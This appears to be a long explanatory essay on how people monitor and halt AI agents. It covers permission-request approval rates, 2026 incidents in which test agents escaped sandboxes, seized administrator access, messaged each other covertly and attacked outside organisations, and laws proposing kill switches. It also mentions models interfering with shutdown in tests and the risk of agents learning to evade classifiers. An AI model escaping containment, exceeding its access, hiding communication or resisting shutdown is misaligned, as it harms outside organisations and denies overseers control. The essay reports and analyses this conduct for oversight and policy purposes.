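Anthropic measured how often people reject dangerous permission requests. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, stopped 89% of the same commands.

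Suppose a company's developers answer 25,000 requests a week and one in 10,000 is dangerous. That rate is invented, because the real one is unknown. The developers would get an average of 2.5 dangerous requests a week and approve about 2.2 of them, while a classifier that caught 89% would let through about 0.3.

Developers at work may not do quite this badly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, although knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. Its other data show that users don't simply agree to everything, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. That figure doesn't measure how many dangers people catch, because a user may reject a plan just because they prefer a different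 approach. But a plan gives users something to think about, and there are far fewer plans than permission requests.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. An AI model also did the grading.

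People who stop approving each action may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9% over the same range of experience. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

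I think the reasons for interrupting matter more than the size of the increase. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, and another 17% of interruptions happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they needed. Preventing harm isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have prevented some. The interruption rate therefore mostly measures how often people steer the agent. The interruptions do at least show that the manual stop works and that users know where it is.

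Whether an interruption comes in time depends on the action. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes, by which time the user may well have left the desk. Someone who is still watching can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong part of a program, and can usually restore the old version. But a command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, or about eight in every 1,000, but a person can prevent those only by stopping the agent beforehand.

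## Alerts and stops in the AI agent incidents of 2026

Whether anyone can stop an AI agent before it does something irreversible depends on what stands between the model and the outside world. An agent has at least two working parts, a model and a conventional program. The model reads the task and proposes an action in text, such as paying an invoice. The program carries out the action using credentials (passwords or access keys) that the owner has supplied, then returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. This repeats until the task ends or somebody halts the program. Without access to tools and services, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists among an agent's components, the model could only propose actions.

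Many agents also have a monitor, software that checks the agent's actions or the model's written reasoning. A monitor that sits between the model and the program can hold an action until it has finished checking, but one that only reads the log can alert somebody only after the agent has acted, which may be a second or months later.

A supervisor with a log-reading monitor is in much the same position as the operator of the solvent tank when its trip is in bypass, since only a person can stop the process. The supervisor may be worse off, because the tank's alarm sounds while there is still room for more solvent, whereas an alert about a completed payment comes after the money has gone and can only help limit further losses. A person can replace the monitor by approving each action beforehand, but users of Claude Code approve nearly all such requests.

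### Four incidents

Between July and September 2026, four cases became public in which AI agents under test had acted against outside organisations without permission. In each case the developer or tester had switched off some of the safeguards that protect ordinary customers.

The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes how agents being tested for hacking ability escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident two weeks later. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (attempts at a task). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human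 maintainer rejected it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers agents that entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the fourth case, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent's task was to research medical spending, so a hacking exercise can't explain its behaviour.

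| Incident | When the agents acted | What signal existed | Who received it | Time until someone stopped it | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alerts about earlier activity on 27 June and 5 July, and a new alert on 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | 9 days from the start of the attack, 23 from the first alert | Staff stopped the evaluation on 20 July and removed accounts the agents had created |
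| AISI | 25–28 July | An alert about unusual data transfers on 28 July | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days from the first action, within an hour of the alert | Staff ended all runs and isolated the machines |
| Anthropic | From April | No live alert; a review of old transcripts on 23–24 July | Anthropic's reviewers | About 3 months for the earliest case | Staff stopped all hacking evaluations on 23 July, too late for these runs |
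| Medicare portal | 18 June | No known alert; a review of old runs by 11 August | OpenAI's security team | Apparently nobody stopped it; 54 days until discovery | None |

AISI's staff reacted fastest. If the first unsanctioned action came 72 hours before the alert and ending the runs took one hour, the halt took up

1 ÷ 73 ≈ 1.4%

of the total time. Halving it would have saved 30 minutes, while a monitor that caught the first action could have saved three days. AISI draws the same lesson. Its security team noticed the traffic through general monitoring after the fact, because it had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

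### The alert on 27 June

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious network activity in the company's research systems. They traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using an internal software store to leave each other messages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents continued, and late on 4 July their activity made the store unavailable. Another alert followed, and this time investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day through a different weakness, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

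Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The decision on 27 June is fairly easy to understand. A test that has agents attack computers will set off alarms designed to detect attacks, so once staff knew where the alert came from, it could have looked like a nuisance alarm.

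The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its own systems. The stop on 5 July had worked, but the company restarted the evaluations after fixing only the faults it had found. Around 26 May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't realise how important the messages were.

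Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate another evaluation run, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which cut off part of the agents' access before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

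### Warnings that reached the wrong people late

Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 runs and found six, from three incidents, in which a model had entered an outside organisation's systems. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. Without that disclosure, the incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer. Other developers who have not searched their records may have had similar incidents.

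Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Two of the three incidents happened in a single run each. If reviewers check a random 10% of transcripts (an invented figure), they have a 10% chance of seeing any one such run. The other incident involved four runs, which raises the chance of seeing at least one to

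1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. Even then the review would come after the agent had finished.

The three models also behaved differently when they encountered evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped on its own, but only after breaking into a company's application. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest of the three stopped, but rightly cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. An owner also can't rely on an agent to stop itself when stopping depends on the agent correctly understanding its situation.

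In the Medicare case, the warning had to pass between organisations. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (1 December 2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, Australian time, after reviewing its agents' past runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

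The agency's security team opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI attributed the month between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

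OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, but the agent had read internal files and written a small test file to the server. Anyone else who found the weakness could presumably still have exploited it. OpenAI knew about the weakness, but only Services Australia could fix the portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

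TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay from breach to notification at 84 days. OpenAI did not know about the breach for about two thirds of that time, and the remaining 30 days passed after it found out. Better monitoring could shorten the first period, but shortening the second requires someone whose job is to contact affected organisations quickly, through a channel that their staff watch.

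### What keeps running after a halt

A person usually halts an agent by ending the program that carries out its actions. This stops the program from taking further actions but doesn't undo what it has already done or cancel what it has already started.

An agent that buys supplies for a firm might ask a second agent to negotiate with a supplier, schedule a bank payment for midnight and email a warehouse to ship some goods. If the supervisor then ends the first agent's program at six in the evening, the second agent will keep negotiating because it runs as a separate program. The bank will still make the payment at midnight, and the warehouse will still ship the goods the next morning. The supervisor may be able to stop the second agent directly, but has to ask the bank to cancel the payment and the warehouse to cancel the shipment.

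During OpenAI's clean-up in the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six sets of running software that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. Six days later OpenAI shut down another saved version from the same family that it had identified only after the earlier shutdown.

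Even shutting down those models completely would not have been enough. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store. At AISI, one agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would do something similar. AISI also needed help from GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove what the agents had left there.

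In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, which it believed was part of the exercise. Over about an hour, 15 outside systems downloaded and ran the package. The package was the main danger, and once it was online, stopping the agent would not have removed it. The registry's security system removed it automatically, so the effective stop came from an organisation that had no part in the test.

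Cancelling an agent's credentials can stop more than ending its program does, because it also cuts off copies of the agent that nobody has listed. But this works poorly if several agents share a credential. Many of OpenAI's research agents used the same one for the software store, so cancelling it would have cut off harmless work too, and it was impossible to tell from the credential alone which agent had used it. OpenAI began removing the shared credential from new research work on 5 and 6 July. It has since been developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by agent, task or type of work.

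### Monitors that can block

Anthropic has since moved the check to before the action. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. This reconnects the alarm to an automatic stop, and the person investigates after the agent has stopped.

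This is a good choice for tests because a false stop usually costs no more than a repeated run. It also deals with the problem of rare dangers. If a monitor had caught all six harmful runs in Anthropic's review and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would have produced about 1,416 alerts, of which

6 ÷ 1,416 ≈ 0.4%

were real. A person reading them would soon come to expect nothing. But if the monitor pauses each run first, slow or sceptical reading no longer gives the agent more time to act. With AISI's tasks, the same monitor would flag ten harmful runs and about one harmless one, so its alerts would seem far more reliable even though it worked in exactly the same way.

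Someone still has to decide whether to lift a block, and they can also get it wrong. When Anthropic used automated monitors to find flawed training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

When a classifier both blocks actions and raises alerts, an action it misses triggers neither response, as when an alarm and a trip share a sensor. Anthropic's other safeguards, including stronger sandboxes and later monitoring of transcripts, might catch some of what the classifier misses. For training, Anthropic modified the classifier so that models would have less incentive to learn to evade it. The difficulty, which Orseau and Armstrong identified, is that a system trained by reward can learn from being interrupted.

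OpenAI's new monitoring leaves more of the response to people. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

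According to OpenAI's technical report, staff carried out the pause, so Fortune (2026) overstated it by calling it automatic. The report says the company is still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. This would resemble the train warning system that brakes unless the driver responds, though with a much longer delay.

The new rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody judged a stop necessary. Under the new rule, staff would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the evaluation running. They might still have made the same mistake by classifying the activity as normal for a hacking test.

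Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time, but this is the company's own judgement, made after it knew what to look for. An hour would have been too long for Mythos 5's malicious package unless the alert had come before publication, because 15 systems ran the package in about an hour.

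OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company previously focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and its most advanced training, and did not cover all research work that used tools. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen.

### Paused training and narrower access

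Both companies also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. As of 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks and stopped testing unreleased models' hacking abilities until it had added safeguards. These pauses are evidence that developers can halt expensive work when they decide to, but they are little evidence of how fast anyone can stop an agent that has already begun to cause harm.

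In a later assessment of its models' behaviour in the incidents, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that an agent can't solve within the rules. The tests may help predict which models need closer supervision, although Anthropic says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

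Changes to access may do more than pauses or better tests. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to its most sensitive systems, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most of this work came before the July incidents, but it did not cover the partner's test environment where they happened. OpenAI also reduced permanent privileges in its research systems and restricted which of those systems could reach the internet.

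The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, recommended similar measures in interim advice on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to first ask how much autonomy a system needs, and that it recommends sandboxes and tightly controlled access for riskier uses. Damore's summary of the advice adds that each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials. A supervisor could then cut off one agent without affecting the others, and later agents could use a credential left behind by an earlier one only briefly.

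The NCSC also wants people to monitor high-risk activity in real time and be able to intervene. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the agency urged organisations to keep the ability to shut agents down. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that an agent's instructions should specify when it must stop and seek human approval. These instructions are useful, but an agent that misreads its situation may not recognise when to stop. Mythos 5, for example, wrote that publishing its package would be wrong if it were on the real internet, then mistakenly concluded that it wasn't.

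Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes earlier, more basic NCSC advice from May, which says organisations should decide before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves, and who may approve restarting it. The second of these might have mattered more in July. None of this advice includes measurements of how much it reduces harm, and the NCSC plans to replace its August advice with formal guidance.

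### Permissions or a stop button

A sceptic could argue that stop buttons distract from the real problem of agents having permissions they don't need. Nobody pressed a button during Anthropic's incidents or the Medicare breach because nobody knew that anything was wrong. A properly sealed sandbox would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents without anyone having to watch. A stop button may also make owners feel safer giving an agent broad access, and a law requiring one could encourage the same mistake. AISI seems to have accepted much of this argument, since it will now require a reason for giving an agent internet access in hacking tests instead of allowing it by default.

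The Hugging Face attack is the best reason not to rely on permissions alone. OpenAI had meant to keep those agents off the internet, but the restrictions failed, and after that only detection and a stop could limit the damage. Some jobs also need broad access, such as the Medicare agent's search for public information. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the stop needs to be somewhere the agent has no permission to change.

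A rough calculation shows how the two protections combine. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 360 actions in an hour, the longest that OpenAI's procedure should normally allow between detection and a pause. If 0.8% of them are irreversible, which is Anthropic's estimate for agents in ordinary use, the expected number is

360 × 0.008 ≈ 2.9

before the pause. Removing the permissions behind nine tenths of those actions would cut this to about 0.3, and so would pausing the agent after six minutes. Doing both would bring it down to about 0.03. The calculation assumes that irreversible actions are spread evenly over the hour, but an agent that has gone wrong might take one immediately. Narrower permissions could still prevent that one, while a pause that waits for an alert about it could not.

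## What laws and standards require of oversight and stop controls

The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button, or something like it, for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a water supply. The rule on human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of 27 July 2026). It requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

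### Article 14, clause by clause

A provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

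The first three clauses give the overseer knowledge, and the last two give what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. The clause on automation bias is probably the easiest to satisfy formally, since a provider could put a warning in the manual. But teaching the students in Skitka's study about the bias prevented only some of their errors.

The power to disregard an output is enough when the system only makes recommendations. A recruiter who distrusts a candidate's score can ignore it, and nothing happens until the recruiter decides. A system that opens valves or makes payments acts without waiting for a person to decide, so its overseer needs the fifth ability. The stop must also leave the system in a "safe state". Boeing's cut-out switches halted MCAS, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew still had a badly trimmed aircraft and a manual trim wheel they could not turn.

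Article 14 has an extra rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is stricter than the arrangement in Skitka's experiment, where pairs worked side by side. However, EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where someone can lose their liberty because of a wrong match.

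### Alerts without a working stop

Suppose an AI system runs a water utility's pumps. Its screen shows clear alerts, but the stop button is not connected to anything. The provider could make two arguments that the system complies with Article 14. First, operators must have the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Second, the last ability is to "intervene" or "interrupt", so an operator who can change a pump's settings can arguably intervene without a working stop button.

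These arguments look weak for a system that can do harm while it runs. Oversight must be effective, aim to prevent or minimise risks, and be commensurate with the system's risks and autonomy. An alert cannot prevent harm if nobody can act on it. The utility's system would therefore probably fail these requirements unless changing the settings could reliably end the danger, while recruitment software without a stop button might well meet them. No court has had to decide this, because the duties do not apply yet.

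A stop that works too slowly is a harder case because Article 14 sets no time limit. A button that halts the pumps in six minutes satisfies the last clause, taken alone, even if the flood starts in five minutes. An inspector would have to rely on the general requirement that oversight be effective, and would need a way to measure the time available.

The product may also come without a stop control. A provider can build an oversight measure into the system or identify one for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place. For example, the provider might instruct the utility in a manual to install a cut-off on the pumps' power supply. Someone who inspected only the software could not tell whether the utility had done so.

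Perez lists several questions that Article 14 leaves open: who may stop the system, when they may stop it, what counts as a safe state, what to do about a system that evades the stop, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Another part of the Act partly answers the first question by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But it doesn't specify, for example, whether a night-shift operator may halt pumps without calling a manager. The Deepwater Horizon's captain had a disconnect button on his bridge but did not know he could order its use.

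### Who has to prove it, and when

The provider is mainly responsible for showing that a high-risk system complies with the Act. Before selling the system, it must assess conformity and cover the oversight measures in the technical documentation. It must also demonstrate conformity if a regulator makes a reasoned request. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does the initial assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to press the stop button before the system goes on sale. Deployers' duties include monitoring the system and suspending its use if they find that it presents a serious risk.

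The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. As of December 2026, Article 14 is law, but no provider has to comply with it for another year.

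Even if it had been in force, it would probably not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were in an internal evaluation.

### Surveys of other rules

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven impose a binding duty to be able to stop an AI system. None of the seven fully explains how the companies involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The count doesn't show what share of AI systems the seven cover, because it gives each instrument equal weight even though a single EU regulation covers a great many systems. Legislators have written more exact rules for other machines. In 1893 the US Congress required railways to fit trains with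 continuous brakes so that the engineer of each train "can control its speed".

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 oversight policies and compared them with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies call for. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms.

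Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before the public or its representatives approved the plan. A benefits office, for example, might plant wrong recommendations among real ones and count how many its caseworkers catch. This would be slow and expensive for a minor tool, but the agency would learn its own staff's error rate before relying on them.

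The EDPS traces similar failures to false assumptions, including the assumption that an automated system will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case. The system may not detect that a case is unusual, or may have no mechanism for handing over, in which case the overseer gets no signal to take over. Uber's car in Tempe did not signal its uncertainty about the pedestrian until 0.2 seconds before impact.

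Another false assumption is that overseers have the authority to change the result. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but its members had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so better alerts would not have helped them. EDPS says its paper is not a legal interpretation, so a company can't treat it as a guide to complying with Article 14.

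For industrial plants, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology is the computers that control physical equipment. One of the guide's four principles covers oversight and failsafes, so that people stay responsible for decisions and an AI failure does not bring down a critical process. The guide is voluntary. It fits well with the separate safety system that IEC 61511 describes. If an AI model that chooses a pump's speed has no access to the trip's logic, it cannot disable the trip, even when the speed it chooses is badly wrong.

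### Kill switches

A "kill switch" law can require companies to be able to stop their systems, authorize officials to order a stop, or do both. The US government has already forced a stop without a law designed for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, citing national security and a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

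Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. After training a classifier to block the method, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. A developer can therefore quickly withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls, but if it can't block users selectively, an order aimed at some users may cut off everyone.

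The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to have stop controls and let the government order their use. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce a system's computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

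According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the system, so the smallest of them would lose a year's revenue from it in

500 ÷ 20 = 25 days

of defying an order. That is a strong incentive to obey, though it does nothing for a company that tries to obey and finds that its stop doesn't work.

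Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum and do no more. His first point is persuasive, because for four days after Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, officials would not have known whom to order to stop. But the duty to maintain a stop control can help even when officials are slow, because the company can use the control itself. Whether a minimum standard lowers safety depends on what companies would otherwise do, and after the attack OpenAI was still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company.

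The bill may also not cover unreleased models. According to Anadolu Agency, it applies only to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn money from it. If "system" means each model separately, the bill would not cover a model still in testing. All four incidents that became public between July and September involved agents under test.

In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials and outside experts for recommendations by 16 November. These were to include recommendations on a shutoff switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would keep verifying, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order did not require anyone to install a switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports. Its preamble refers to agents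 that worked together to defeat security protocols. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down completely.

The resulting recommendations go further than the order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that companies develop verified shutdown protocols and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a shutdown order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

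| | EU, Article 14 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the system | People the deployer assigns | The company, or Homeland Security by order | The company, or the state by order |
| Evidence needed for an official order | Does not deal with official orders | A listed incident, such as an AI system sabotaging its shutdown, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
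| Speed | No limit given | As soon as practicable after an order | Order takes effect immediately |
| Who checks | Mostly the provider | Federal auditors and inspectors | Licensed independent organisations |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 | A bill, not law | Proposals that need legislation |

California's proposals answer more of Perez's questions than the other two texts do, particularly on evidence and on when a system may resume. They also address the problem that stopping a system at one point can leave work running elsewhere. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that developers would prepare their protocols with cloud providers, and that the protocols would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. The article also says the report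 acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. A developer has no direct way to shut down copies of its model that other people hold.

Faster reporting might achieve as much as the shutdown power. The experts want companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal 30 days after discovering the breach. A report to California would have given an official a reason to ask whether anyone had told the portal's owner, though the report itself would not have gone to the owner.

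None of this is binding yet. Perez found in early October that Congress had enacted no law on stopping AI, and any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In California, legislators can propose new bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

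### Who gains from a powerless overseer

Rules that require a person but not a working stop can leave that person with the blame but without control. Critics applied the term "moral crumple zone" to the Tempe case. The term comes from a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, an operator who absorbs the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A light on the control panel showed that a relief valve had been signaled to close, but the valve had stuck open. Much of the early blame fell on the operators who had relied on the light.

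In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what that person is for, and that one possible role is to absorb liability. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an accident costs a firm $10 million and happens once in 20 years, or $500,000 a year on average. If a named overseer shifts 40% of that cost away from the firm, the firm saves $200,000 a year. An independent stop that prevented 40% of the accidents would save it the same amount. If the overseer is cheaper than the stop, the firm has a financial reason to choose the overseer, even though only the stop prevents accidents.

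The incentive is weaker when the overseer is an employee, because employers usually have to pay damages for their employees' negligence. A firm gains more when the overseer is a customer, such as the driver of a partly automated car, or when the question is criminal guilt or public reputation.

Laws that apply only to fully automated decisions create a second incentive. EU data protection law restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could add an employee who approves every recommendation and claim that the restriction no longer applies. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The EDPS's proposal to presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations would narrow it further.

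### What a named overseer can still add

Crootof, Kaminski and Price find that people in automated systems do more than prevent errors. A person can also explain a decision, answer for it, slow the process down, or treat the people it affects with respect. Someone who has lost a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their side, even if the caseworker makes no fewer mistakes than the software. The EDPS gives the example of a claimant whose documents contradict the income they declared. A caseworker can listen to the claimant's explanation, which a program may have no category for.

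This is a good reason to keep people in decisions about other people's lives, where a day's delay seldom causes irreversible harm. It is a much weaker reason to rely on a person to close the inlet valve at the solvent tank, because using a float switch instead affects nobody's dignity.

Naming an overseer helps with accountability even if that person has no stop button, because it gives investigators someone to question and outsiders someone to contact, which Services Australia's public inbox did not. According to Sterz and colleagues, however, a person without causal power isn't morally responsible for the harm, so blaming the overseer requires that they had a stop button or some other way to change the outcome. A company could therefore name one person to answer questions about a system and make another person, with the authority and budget to install a stop, answerable for whether it works.

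Adding a person can also make a system worse. The EDPS quotes Crootof and her co-authors on hybrid systems in which "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed" while the machine runs too fast for people to make an informed decision. An approval step that takes a minute and catches no errors has both problems.

### What an auditor could test

Most of these rules could be enforced better if regulators asked for measurements in addition to documents. The simplest is a drill, where the auditor creates a harmless fault without warning the operator and sees whether the system stops. The number of drills matters. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent drills is

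(1 − p)ⁿ

If operators fail one time in ten, the chance that they pass every drill falls below 5% only after 29 drills. A company would therefore need 29 flawless drills to support a claim that its operators fail less than one time in ten, and 299 to support a claim of less than one in a hundred. At one drill a month, the first would take about two and a half years and the second about 25. Testing is easier in software because a tester can plant hundreds of false commands in a week, much as Anthropic's research vendor did with its paid testers.

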